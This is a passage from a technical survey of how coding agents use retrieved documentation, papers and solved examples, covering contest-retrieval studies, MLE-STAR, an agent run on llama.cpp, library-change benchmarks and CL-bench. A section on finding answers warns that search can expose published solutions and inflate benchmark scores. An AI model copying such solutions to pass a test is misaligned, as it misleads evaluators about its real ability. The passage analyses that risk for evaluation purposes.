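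The obvious program tries every possible start and end, about 14 trillion periods in all. At 100 million periods a second, that would take 38 hours. A sliding window passes through the readings only once. It adds one reading at a time to the end of the period, and whenever the level has varied too much, it drops readings from the start until the period qualifies again. Two short lists keep track of the highest and lowest levels. Each reading enters and leaves each list at most once, so the program finishes in seconds.

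Both programs give the right answer without an error message, so an agent that writes the slow one and tests it on a small file gets no sign that it should search for a faster method.

The sliding window is an old algorithm that probably appears many times in every large model's training data. A model's main difficulty with such algorithms is recognising when to use them. It has the same difficulty with newer methods, and its training data may also contain little or nothing about them.

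### Textbook chapters and solved problems

Programming contests are a convenient test because their problems are told as stories that don't name the algorithm needed, and their time limits rule out slow solutions. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students. GPT-4 alone solved 8.7% of them. About 38% of its attempts ran out of time, while only about 1% had syntax errors or the wrong format, so the model could write valid code but its method was often too slow.

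The researchers then let GPT-4 search either an online textbook with 30 chapters on contest algorithms or the rest of the 307 problems with their solutions. GPT-4 first drafted a solution and explained it in English. The researchers used the draft and the problem together as a BM25 query, since a draft is likely to name algorithms that the problem leaves out. In some runs, GPT-4 could also revise its program up to three times after seeing the program's results on the sample tests.

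| What GPT-4 received | Problems solved |
|---|---:|
| Only the problem | 8.70% |
| A textbook chapter | 10.26% |
| Results of its own attempts | 12.38% |
| A textbook chapter and solved problems | 12.54% |
| Two solved problems | 14.33% |
| Solved problems and results of its own attempts | 20.20% |

Retrieving solved problems helped GPT-4 more than retrieving textbook chapters, and adding a chapter to the solved problems lowered the score. The researchers suggest that the long chapters made the context harder to use. Removing the solutions from the retrieved problems eliminated almost all of the improvement, so GPT-4 must have been using the solutions.

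Including the draft in the search query made little difference. With only the problem as the query, GPT-4 solved 13.36%, and with the draft code and explanation it solved 14.98%, about five more problems out of 307. This may be because a draft built on the wrong algorithm brings up more pages about that algorithm, much as a query containing `load_gauge` brings up old tutorials. The search could also miss for other reasons. For one problem whose official solution uses Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, it returned a chapter on a different graph algorithm because the chapter on Dijkstra was short and scored poorly, though GPT-4 still solved the problem.

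Some of the knowledge that GPT-4 seemed to lack was already in its weights. The researchers took 15 problems that GPT-4 had never solved with any of these methods and had a person tutor it. The tutor could point out that an approach was wrong but could not name the right algorithm. GPT-4 then solved 13 of the 15. However, all but two of the 15 problems came from the easiest level, which requires little knowledge of named algorithms.

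GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The advantage of solved problems over textbook chapters may still hold, though the next two studies found smaller benefits from solved problems.

### Matching by solution

Two problems can share most of their words and still need different algorithms. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that lists its gifts by price. In the first problem, a customer wants the most expensive gift within a budget, which a program can find by repeatedly halving the list (binary search). In the second, the customer wants the set of gifts with the highest total price within the budget, which is the knapsack problem and can't be solved by binary search. A third problem, finding the strongest energy crystal that a spaceship's reactor can safely take, shares few words with the first but can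 also be solved by binary search.

Their retriever, SolveRank, compares embeddings, but its training teaches it to ignore the story. For each training problem, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote new versions with a different story and the same logic, and GPT-4o checked that the logic matched. The training then minimised this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

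Here $s^+$ is the similarity between a problem and its rewritten version, and each $s_j^-$ is its similarity to one of 25 other problems. BM25 selected five of those for the words they shared with the original, and the other 20 were random. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose $\tau$ = 1, there is only one wrong problem, and the gift search is equally similar to the crystal search and the knapsack problem. The loss is then ln 2, or 0.69. If training moves the two similarities 3 apart in the right direction, the loss falls to 0.05.

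In a search for rewritten problems, SolveRank's first result was correct 68% of the time, compared with 13% for BM25. This test favours SolveRank because it was trained on rewrites of the same kind. A more useful measure is how many problems GPT-4o solved with the retrieved examples in its prompt. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and "harder" means an official difficulty rating above 1400.

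| Examples in the prompt | 222 easier problems | 120 harder problems | All 342 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 178 | 36 | 214 |
| Random | 161 | 40 | 201 |
| BM25 | 166 | 42 | 208 |
| SolveRank | 171 | 43 | 214 |

With SolveRank's examples, GPT-4o solved seven more of the harder problems and seven fewer of the easier ones. On the harder problems, random examples produced four of the seven extra solutions, and SolveRank beat BM25 by one problem. An agent could search only when a problem is hard, but problems outside contests have no difficulty rating, so it would have to guess.

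*Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, November 2026) also used random examples as a control, and they gave no benefit. The study tested six models on 81 problems from the public CodeContests collection. Each prompt contained no examples, random solved problems, or up to three solved problems whose text embeddings were similar to that of the problem being tested. Of the 486 attempts in each condition, 87 succeeded without examples, 84 with random ones and 99 with similar ones.

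The gain from similar examples is 2.5 percentage points, which is about one standard error if the attempts were independent. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the models attempted the same problems in each condition, but the study includes no significance test. The researchers also dropped 84 of the 165 test problems because the search found nothing similar enough, so the gain over a whole contest would be smaller. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, went from 50 problems solved to 52. All six models date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need such examples less.

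Ganji (2026) argues in *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* that word search is enough for specialised fields such as wireless engineering. That is plausible for an engineer who asks about a named protocol, but the harbour engineer would need to learn the phrase "sliding window" before searching for it.

### Searching for methods before writing code

In machine learning, the methods themselves go out of date. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models proposed logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for a competition on recognising toxic comments. In image competitions, an existing agent, AIDE, mostly used ResNet, which dates from 2015. The researchers think models favour such methods because they appear often in training data.

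The MLE-STAR agent searches the web before it writes any code. It submits the task description and requests four recent, effective machine-learning models, each with a short example program. The example shows the language model how to call a method that may not have been in its training data. MLE-STAR writes a simple program for each candidate, trains it on part of the data and scores it on the rest. It starts from the best program and merges in the others, one at a time, until the score stops improving. It then switches off parts of the merged program to find out which one affects the score most, and tries new versions of that part.

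The researchers tested MLE-STAR on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models, running it three times on each. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, it earned a medal in 29 of the 66 runs. AIDE earned 17 medals with the same language model.

It isn't clear how many of the 12 extra medals came from searching, because the researchers measured the effect of removing other parts of the system but not the web search. Without the last step, which combines two finished solutions, MLE-STAR earned 25 medals. When they removed a check that stops the program from training on information it won't have in the real test, accuracy in one competition rose from 82% to 87% on the agent's own test data but fell from 80% to 73% on the real test. Some of the extra medals may also reflect more reliable programs, since AIDE failed to produce a valid entry in 14 runs and MLE-STAR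 in only three.

The search changed which methods the agent used. For images, MLE-STAR mostly used EfficientNet, from 2019, and the vision transformer, published in 2021. Both are newer than ResNet, but neither was recent by 2025. The search never returned RealMLP, a 2024 method for tabular data, and MLE-STAR used it only after a person added a description of it. Searching for recent methods seems to favour those old enough for many people to have written about them, which is the same bias that pretraining data has.

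### A run on llama.cpp

Coding agents can also find methods in competing projects. In April 2026, SkyPilot, which develops software for running programs on cloud machines, described an attempt to speed up llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. SkyPilot gave Claude Code four cloud machines and had it make a small model, TinyLlama, run faster on their processors. The agent tried more than 30 changes in about three hours for $29.

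At first the agent worked from the code alone. It made four small changes to matrix multiplication, which takes about 95% of the running time. Three sped up the program by less than 1%, and the fourth slowed it by 2.8%. To generate each token, the computer has to read the entire model, about 0.6 gigabytes, from memory. At 49 tokens per second, that is about 30 gigabytes per second, close to the machine's limit. The processor was mostly waiting for data, so faster arithmetic didn't help.

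Between later rounds of experiments, the agent read papers and the code of rival projects. The papers were less useful than the code. *Blockbuster* proposed combining a large block of the calculation into a single pass, but the agent couldn't make this work with the compressed format of the model's weights. The best idea in ik_llama.cpp, a modified copy of llama.cpp, was already in the original. llama.cpp's own code for graphics cards was more useful, because it combined two steps that the code for ordinary processors still ran separately.

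Programmers call this fusing operations. For example, one part of the program copied a list of numbers, then multiplied each number by a constant, then added a second list. For a list of $n$ numbers, the three passes read $4n$ numbers and write $3n$. A fused version makes one pass, reading $2n$ and writing $n$. Of the five changes the agent kept, four fused operations and the fifth altered how the program divides work among processor cores.

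A fused operation never stores its intermediate result, so the program first has to check that no other step needs it. The graphics-card code called an existing function to do this. The agent copied the idea of fusing operations but wrote its own check and left that condition out. It found the mistake when it reviewed its changes.

SkyPilot's main result is that text generation became 15% faster on Intel processors. The table shows the underlying speeds in tokens per second, with averages and standard deviations over five runs. One of the five changes works only when flash attention is on, an existing llama.cpp option that processes part of the calculation in small blocks.

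| Version | Flash attention | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | Off | 48.90 ± 0.50 |
| First three changes | Off | 49.33 ± 0.37 |
| Original | On | 41.37 ± 19.24 |
| All five changes | On | 47.62 ± 0.59 |

The 15% comes from comparing the last two rows. The standard deviation of the original version's speed is 46.5% of its average, but SkyPilot recommends trusting only results where it is below 2%. With five runs, the standard error of that average is 8.6 tokens per second, more than the gain of 6.25. Four runs at 50 tokens per second and one that stalled at 7 would give the same average and spread. In that case, the original code would usually have been faster than the new code. The finished version is also slower than the original with flash attention turned off.

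The figure is also implausible because, if matrix multiplication takes 95% of the time, even removing everything else would speed the program up by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 5%. The reported 5% gain on ARM processors is at that limit. Its baseline (94.07 ± 19.87) varied less than the Intel one, but its standard deviation was still 21% of the average, far above 2%.

Prompt processing, which is limited more by arithmetic than by memory, improved most clearly. With flash attention off, the first three changes raised its speed by 2.5%, from 210.65 ± 0.64 to 215.97 ± 1.52 tokens per second. But SkyPilot attributes the other two changes to the agent's reading.

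SkyPilot also didn't run a second agent for the same three hours without the reading. The first round is a poor substitute because it had only four experiments. Their failure had already led the agent to conclude that memory was the bottleneck, and it might have gone on to fuse operations without reading anything. The run shows well how an agent can pick up an idea from related code, but it is weak evidence that reading made llama.cpp faster.

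### Writing code from papers

An agent that has found a paper still has to implement its method in code. The necessary details are scattered across text, formulas and tables, and some are often missing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists a 2025 benchmark of 212 tasks based on new machine-learning research, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 37.3%. Current models should score considerably higher.

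Processing papers in advance can make them easier to use. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes a system for applied mathematics that stores pseudocode from papers on "cards". When its agent needs an existing algorithm for comparison, it can work from the card without downloading the paper. Other agents search while they work. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent working for more than 20 hours on a method for training neural networks found papers that other groups had written at about the same time and implemented their methods for comparison. The researchers caution that the agent's search doesn't replace a thorough search by a person.

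*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures what retrieval contributes when a system writes code from a research paper. The system, also called DeepCode, splits the paper at its headings, extracts the algorithms and settings, and plans the whole program before writing it file by file. For difficult files, it can also look up similar code in other projects. The test used papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. An automated judge compared the code with a detailed checklist but didn't run it.

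With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, looking up similar code raised the score by up to 70% from a base between 0.35 and 0.38. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the stronger model already knew the usual ways of writing such code. It may also have seen the papers in training, since they had been public for more than a year. The comparison covers only three papers, but it held the rest of the system fixed, which neither SkyPilot nor Nam and colleagues did.

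*PACE* (October 2026) made the same kind of comparison in mathematics. It tested a system that searches for proofs, keeping the model settings and tasks the same and changing only the system's access to literature. The system did better on all three measures of success with access to abstracts from before a fixed date than with no web access. As with algorithms, a useful earlier result in mathematics may be worded quite differently from the problem. But an agent writing a program can also learn by running it.

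In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) started from published methods. ChatGPT's research tool found most of the papers, and Claude Code then had to reproduce a result from each and improve on it. It reported success in all eleven cases, including a pattern-mining program that ran 6.4 times faster. Suwannik didn't audit the code or check whether the improvements were new. The network-security comparison used a simplified simulator because the original was proprietary. Suwannik also didn't test Claude Code without the source papers, and several of the gains came from a new algorithm instead of a better version of the published one, so the source papers may have served mainly to define the problem and a score to beat.

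### Finding a method and finding the answer

A search for a method may find a finished solution to the exact problem. That is usually the best result for a programmer who just needs working code, provided the licence allows copying. In a benchmark, it spoils the score, which is meant to measure whether the agent can apply a method to a new problem.

A few published solutions can account for most of an agent's apparent gain from search. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a benchmark without search and 55% with it. If solutions to a fifth of the problems are online and the agent copies them all, its score on those problems rises from 40% to 100%. This adds 12 points to the overall score, so everything else it found accounts for only 3 of the 15 points gained.

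The Kaggle tests carry this risk because competitors often publish their solutions after a competition ends. MLE-STAR's search prompt includes the competition's description and a request for models "to win the above competition", which could easily lead to the winning entry. Nam and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the agent's programs with popular discussion posts in 75 pairs, and it judged every program to be sufficiently new. The posts covered only 7 of the 22 competitions, and Gemini was checking whether a program had simply copied the post, so an agent that took the winner's choice of model and wrote its own code would have passed.

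For DeepCode's test, Li and colleagues blocked access to the code that the papers' authors had published and to known copies by other people. An agent with unrestricted web access could have opened these finished solutions. A blocklist can't catch copies that nobody has noticed. *PACE* excluded any document version released after a fixed date, which also keeps out later write-ups of the same proof. These precautions show that search can expose solutions, but not how often an agent would use them. Running the same agent with and without the blocklist would give an estimate.

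Even a closed collection can contain something close to the answer. The contest in the Olympiad study sometimes reused a story for problems at different levels. For about a third of the problems that GPT-4 solved only with retrieval, at least one retrieved problem had the same story. Shi and colleagues note that the algorithms usually differed greatly, so GPT-4 still had to do more than copy.

Even with search turned off, a model may have seen the solutions in training. Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 36 problems published after their training cutoffs, and no model solved any of them. The sample is small and the contest gets harder every year, so the lack of memorized solutions may not fully explain the failures. A cleaner test would use problems newer than the model's training data and let the model search only pages published before the problems appeared.

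## Whether the model follows what it has retrieved

An agent that has found the right page for `tidelog` 3.0 can still write the old name, `load_gauge`, because it learned that name in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes such context-memory conflicts from conflicts between retrieved passages and from contradictions within the training data.

### How far a page has to shift the odds

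Suppose that, without the page, the model is 99 times as likely to write the old name as the new one. If $x$ is the request and $z$ the page, let $K$ be the factor by which the page multiplies the odds of the new name:

$$\frac{p(\text{new}\mid x,z)}{p(\text{old}\mid x,z)} = K\times\frac{p(\text{new}\mid x)}{p(\text{old}\mid x)}$$

The new name becomes more likely than the old one only if $K$ is greater than 99. With $K$ = 50, the model would still use the old name about two times in three. With $K$ = 1,000, it would use the new name 91% of the time. If the training data had included the 450 newer pages from the earlier example, the odds of the new name would start at about 1 to 13, and $K$ = 50 would raise its probability to 79%.

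$K$ compares the model's behaviour with and without the page, and its value can change with the wording of the page, the task and the other code in the context. The model doesn't itself keep a list of odds and multiply them by a number for each page.

Experiments on general-knowledge questions suggest that $K$ varies widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, and models kept the answer from memory 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent text that supported a different answer, and the models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If the same holds for code, models should follow a documentation page that explains a change and uses the new name in examples more often than a single line in a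 changelog.

A high $K$ is useful only if the page is right for the task. In the same paper, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was given a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also found that all 15 models tested had trouble when the supplied text came from a different time than the question.

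To measure a conflict directly, researchers have to know what a model would answer without the page. *ReCon* (2026) therefore first asks each question with no documents. The researchers can then add text that supports the right answer if the model got it wrong, or text that contradicts the right answer if the model got it right. The study closest to the `tidelog` example relies on release dates instead.

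### A test of 270 library changes

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes from the release notes of eight Python libraries, 118 of them from SciPy. In 45 cases, the maintainers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. Another 128 altered a function's name, parameters or return type, and 97 added a new function.

Eleven models wrote a short example program for each change. The prompt always asked for the updated function and included a brief description of the change. A fuller version also included the function's documentation.

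The researchers measured success in two stages. First, GPT-5 mini judged whether each program at least partly adopted the change. Its judgments matched the researchers' own on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the adopting programs with the library version that introduced the change. On average, models given only the description adopted the change 74.6% of the time, and 42.6% of the adopting programs ran. With documentation, average adoption rose to 92.9%, and the average share of adopting programs that ran rose to 66.4%.

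The 66.4% figure excludes programs that ignored the change, so it overstates how often a request produced working code. The table instead shows the share of all 2,970 programs that both adopted the change and ran, calculated from the published counts. Each column's prompt adds something to the previous column's prompt.

| Kind of change | Changes | Description only | Documentation added | Reasoning added | Self-reflection added |
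|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deprecated or removed | 45 | 31% | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| Modified | 128 | 35% | 50% | 52% | 59% |
| New | 97 | 33% | 61% | 63% | 73% |
| All | 270 | 34% | 58% | 60% | 67% |

Documentation made by far the largest difference. Unlike the descriptions in LibEvoBench, it included the function's name and parameters.

Modified functions were the hardest. Ashik and colleagues suggest this is because a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with what the model remembers. Documentation didn't help every model with these changes. With it, CodeLlama 13B's working programs fell from 44 to 17 out of 128 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 94 to 87, while the 7B and 34B versions of CodeLlama improved. A long page may sometimes distract a model that would have succeeded with a short description.

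### Self-reflection

In the last column, the prompt includes a checklist. After writing the program, the model has to confirm that the removed function doesn't appear, that the replacement has all its required parameters, that there are no invented arguments, and that the code is valid Python. If a check fails, it rewrites the program. The model makes these checks by reading its code, without running it.

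Self-reflection raised the share of working programs from 60% to 67%, but the gain was uneven across models. On new functions, the four DeepSeek-R1 models produced 103 more working programs, while the other seven models together produced no more than before. On modified functions, CodeLlama 13B alone accounted for 41 of the 104 extra programs. GPT-4o mini, the best model in the study, improved from 75% to 80% across all the changes. The researchers always combined self-reflection with an instruction to reason first, so the effect of self-reflection alone is unknown.

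An agent can often run the code instead, which finds crashes more reliably. Self-reflection may still help with old calls that run without an error. For a known rename, though, searching the finished program for `load_gauge` is quicker and more reliable than asking the model to check.

### How old the models were

The ten open models in the study have between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Today's leading models would probably do much better, so the percentages are less useful than the comparison between prompts.

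The study also assumes that the models had not seen the changes in training. It uses library versions released after December 2023 and lists a cutoff or release date before then for every model. These dates are plausible for DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, but doubtful for the four DeepSeek-R1 models. The paper lists their cutoff as "late 2023", but DeepSeek released them in January 2025 and built them on Qwen models from 2024. Without these four models, the results are 36% with the description, 62% with documentation and 70% with self-reflection, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

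The deprecations are a weaker test of new knowledge. Ashik and colleagues note that 27 of the 45 involve APIs that predate December 2023, so many models may already have known the recommended replacement. This could explain why deprecations had the highest success rate once the prompt included documentation.

### Old names were a small part of the problem

Even with documentation, reasoning and self-reflection, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed. Only 195 of these didn't adopt the change. GPT-5 mini classified 32 of those as using only the old API and 24 as mixing old and new, together less than 2% of all the programs.

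In the other 781 failures, the model adopted the change but its code crashed. Almost half of these crashes were unrelated to the change, and many of those were ordinary syntax errors. In 26.6% of the crashes, the model passed the wrong parameters, and in 16% it misunderstood how the function behaves.

The researchers see the wrong parameters as a sign that models fall back on memorised patterns. That is probably true of some, but their categories group parameters from an older version with ones the model invented. In one example, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function with the rule `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`, which looks more like a misspelling than outdated knowledge.

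Another example fits the usual idea of a context-memory conflict better. GPT-4o mini was asked to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The older function still works, so the substitution would not have mattered to a user who only wanted the result.

These results suggest that a model rarely keeps using an old name when the prompt explicitly asks for the new one and explains it. An ordinary request is harder because the model has to work out from the page that the change applies to its task. For example, a user who asks for code to open a file of tide measurements doesn't mention `read_gauge`.

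### Learning from a whole document

To use an unfamiliar system, a model may have to apply dozens of rules from a manual, which is harder than learning that a function has been renamed. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, test this with CL-bench, a set of 500 expert-written contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them, released in February. Some contexts are fictional, such as the laws of an invented country or a new programming language. Others are altered versions of real material, or come from very recent or specialised documents. The input for a task averages 10,400 tokens and contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to search.

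The tasks depend on the contexts. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that when the CL-bench researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them.

Even with the contexts, GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models in the original study, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no requirements on average, and according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them.

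One task gives the model the programming manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and asks the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the manual. The model is supposed to refuse and write a safe program instead. Gemini 3 Pro met two of the four requirements. It correctly rejected the invented function, but its program left out the required call to `Safety_request_airspace()` and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

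Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied something in it, and 35.3% had the wrong format. Weaker models ignored something in the context more often, in up to 66.3% of their failures. All ten models misapplied something about equally often, in 60% to 66% of their failures.

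Many of these failures aren't context-memory conflicts. A model has no memory of the laws of an invented country, though it may assume they resemble real ones. CL-bench therefore measures the broader ability to learn from a document, and its error types don't show how often old knowledge caused an error.

The scores have improved since February. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, which scored 27.9% at its highest reasoning setting, as the new leader on 24 May. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, so this score is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

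Scores also depend heavily on the judge, the language model that decides whether each answer meets the requirements. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4, which solved only 70 of 1,875 tasks (3.7%) when its own answers were judged. The researchers attribute this mainly to format errors and say that GPT-5.4 may also be a strict judge. Comparisons under the same judge are more informative than the absolute scores.

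### Rules the request doesn't mention

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why models do so poorly on CL-bench. It divides the benchmark's requirements into those about the content of the answer and those about local rules for what a valid answer looks like. In one example, a model has to log anomalies in a stream of events, and a rule elsewhere in the 40,000-token context requires the exact label `Sequence_Gap_Warning` for a skipped event number. A model that spots the missing number but leaves out the label fails the task.

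At least 55.4% of the requirements test local rules, 22.6% test content, and the rest are ambiguous. A reader could infer only 23.3% of the local rules from the user's request alone, but could trace 95.5% to the task or its context.

This could be a problem for search as well as for reading. The introduction to the `tidelog` manual might state that a program must set a reference level before it opens any file. A search for `read_gauge` would return the page about that function and probably miss the introduction.

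Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods of searching or reorganising the context and checking the answer. None beat the 22.6% that GPT-5.1 scored without them by more than one point. The twelve scores are consistent with a sample of 300 tasks, which would give a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the results rule out a large gain but not a small one.

On average, GPT-5.1's failed answers missed more than a third of their requirements. The model missed exactly one requirement in only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures. The researchers describe most failures as near misses because the model met 76% of all the individual requirements, but that description is too generous.

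### Learning a language by running code

Coding agents do much better on some unfamiliar tasks when they can test their work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents simple problems, such as sorting numbers, from the existing EsoLang-Bench collection. The agents had to solve them in four deliberately odd languages. One language, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and its programs are long strings of punctuation.

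Each agent attempted 80 problems in each language. It could run its code locally without limit and submit up to three programs per problem. A problem counted as solved if one of those programs passed all six hidden tests. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The six agents' scores are much closer on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairs to Python projects, where they are within 6.6 points of each other.

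The best agents often avoided writing the strange language themselves. For one problem, Opus's handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. Python let Opus use named variables and reusable functions, and the generator handled the details. When the researchers banned such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus solved fell from 64 to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29.

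The researchers also tried to pass this strategy on to weaker agents by giving them either written advice or a small library of working helper code, without any solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems were solved.

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Helper code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

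The two stronger agents in the table apparently knew the strategy but had trouble building the tools. This is a good reason for maintainers to include working code with their documentation, although the experiment didn't involve a changed library.

A similar trick could help an agent with `tidelog`. It could write a short adapter once and test it:

```python
def load_gauge(path):
    return tidelog.read_gauge(path)
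```

The rest of the project could then use the familiar name, but the old name would stay in the code, where it may confuse the next programmer or agent.

GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of these programming problems but only 27.9% of CL-bench. One likely reason is that it could run code here. The problems were also short and clearly stated, with few hidden rules. The languages are public and decades old, so the models had probably seen some examples in training. They had learned little about the languages, but they also hadn't learned an outdated version that could conflict with what they retrieved.

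An experiment that limited how often agents could run their code provides better evidence that feedback helps. Opus solved more problems as the number of runs allowed per problem rose from three to unlimited, while Haiku stayed near the bottom. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, shows a similar pattern with a more recent model, which suggests that more tools help only models that can use them well. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 in the simplest set-up and 74.5 with the coding agent OpenCode, but GPT-5 mini fell from 48.7 to 34.0 with the same agent.

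### Long contexts and irrelevant passages

Models are also more likely to miss the right page when there is more text around it. On CL-bench, the models solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, by more than 20 points from the shortest inputs to the longest. Length may not be the only cause, because the category with the longest inputs on average also requires models to discover laws from data, which is difficult at any length.

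Models also make less use of evidence in the middle of a long input, according to earlier work summarised in *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026). A context window of a million tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use all of it equally well.

More recent models still make mistakes with long contexts. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 74.0 for GPT-5.5 on a version of MRCR in which the model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar items from a long conversation. An agent faces much the same problem when its context contains documentation for several versions of one library.

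In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of questions about long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 66.7. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 8.3 points but lowered that of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 2.1. Programmers often discuss bugs in similar threads, where the correct fix may come after several wrong ones.

Irrelevant passages can mislead a model even in a short context, as with the pages for `starts_with` and `ends_with`, but cutting text can also lower a model's score. In the *Shapley Context Pruning* experiments, a program designed to keep the most useful parts removed about half of each CL-bench context. GPT-5.4's score barely changed, but Gemini Pro's fell from 6.6% to 4.6% and Qwen3.5+'s from 5.8% to 3.9%. These two scores probably fell because the rules are scattered through the context, so removing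 half of it removes some of them. Pruning should be safer for a list of search results, where whole pages may be irrelevant.

Coding agents have to shorten their contexts during long tasks, usually by replacing older parts with a summary. According to Barbaste and colleagues, aggressive summaries protect against "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its context fills up, but keeping more of the recent text helps the model reason coherently. If a summary drops the line about `read_gauge`, the page no longer has any effect and the odds return to 99 to 1. An agent can guard against this by writing the new name in a project file or by reopening the documentation before it edits the code.

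### Remedies for missed instructions

The largest gains on CL-bench came from having the model write down the rules before it answers. In Zhong and colleagues' method, the model works in four steps:

1. It lists the rules in the context that a valid answer must follow.
2. It writes a draft with the list in front of it.
3. It checks the draft against each rule.
4. It repairs whatever it got wrong.

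Without access to the benchmark's own requirements, the model produced lists that covered 94.4% of the local rules the benchmark tested. So it could find most of the rules when asked, but it didn't reliably apply them when it answered directly.

Two other methods make the model work through the context more deliberately. *From Context to Skills* (2026) turns the context into written skills that the model can consult. *ContextGuard* has the model audit its own answer, and Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench* lists ContextGuard's results.

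| Method | Model | CL-bench before | CL-bench after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rule list, check and repair | GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Rule list, check and repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Rule list, check and repair | Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| Written skills | GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| Self-audit | Qwen3.5-9B | 10.4% | 15.8% |

All five gains are between five and just over six points. They are worth having, but more than 70% of the tasks remained unsolved in every case, and each method requires extra work from the model.

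The list itself seems to matter more than the extra computation. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model lists from other tasks, its score fell below its starting score. General criticism that used the same amount of computation did not improve the score, and neither did writing the answer before the list. A programmer can apply this approach by asking an agent to list the requirements in a library's manual before it writes any code.

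Asking a model for more answers has limits. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), a related benchmark based on everyday material such as bank statements, the chance that at least one answer was correct rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly after eight. Repeated attempts are also useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer, which tests can often do for code but not for most questions about a bank statement.

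Another approach changes how the software picks each token. Contrastive decoding compares the model's probabilities with and without the page and exaggerates the difference. A common form is

$$\tilde p(y)\propto p(y\mid x,z)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha$ = 1, the odds are multiplied by $K$ twice. If the odds of the new name start at 1 to 99 and $K$ is 50, the page alone raises them to about 1 to 2, and contrastive decoding raises them to about 25 to 1.

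But contrastive decoding also exaggerates every other effect of the page, including effects on words where there was no conflict. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) criticises existing versions for such side effects and adds a classification step to guide how the model generates its answer. Contrastive decoding also needs the model's token probabilities, so it is mainly an option for people who run open models themselves.

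## When the retrieved source is wrong

Methods that make a model follow its sources more closely also make it follow bad ones. A model therefore has to judge whether a page is accurate and whether it applies to the version in use.

### How pages mislead

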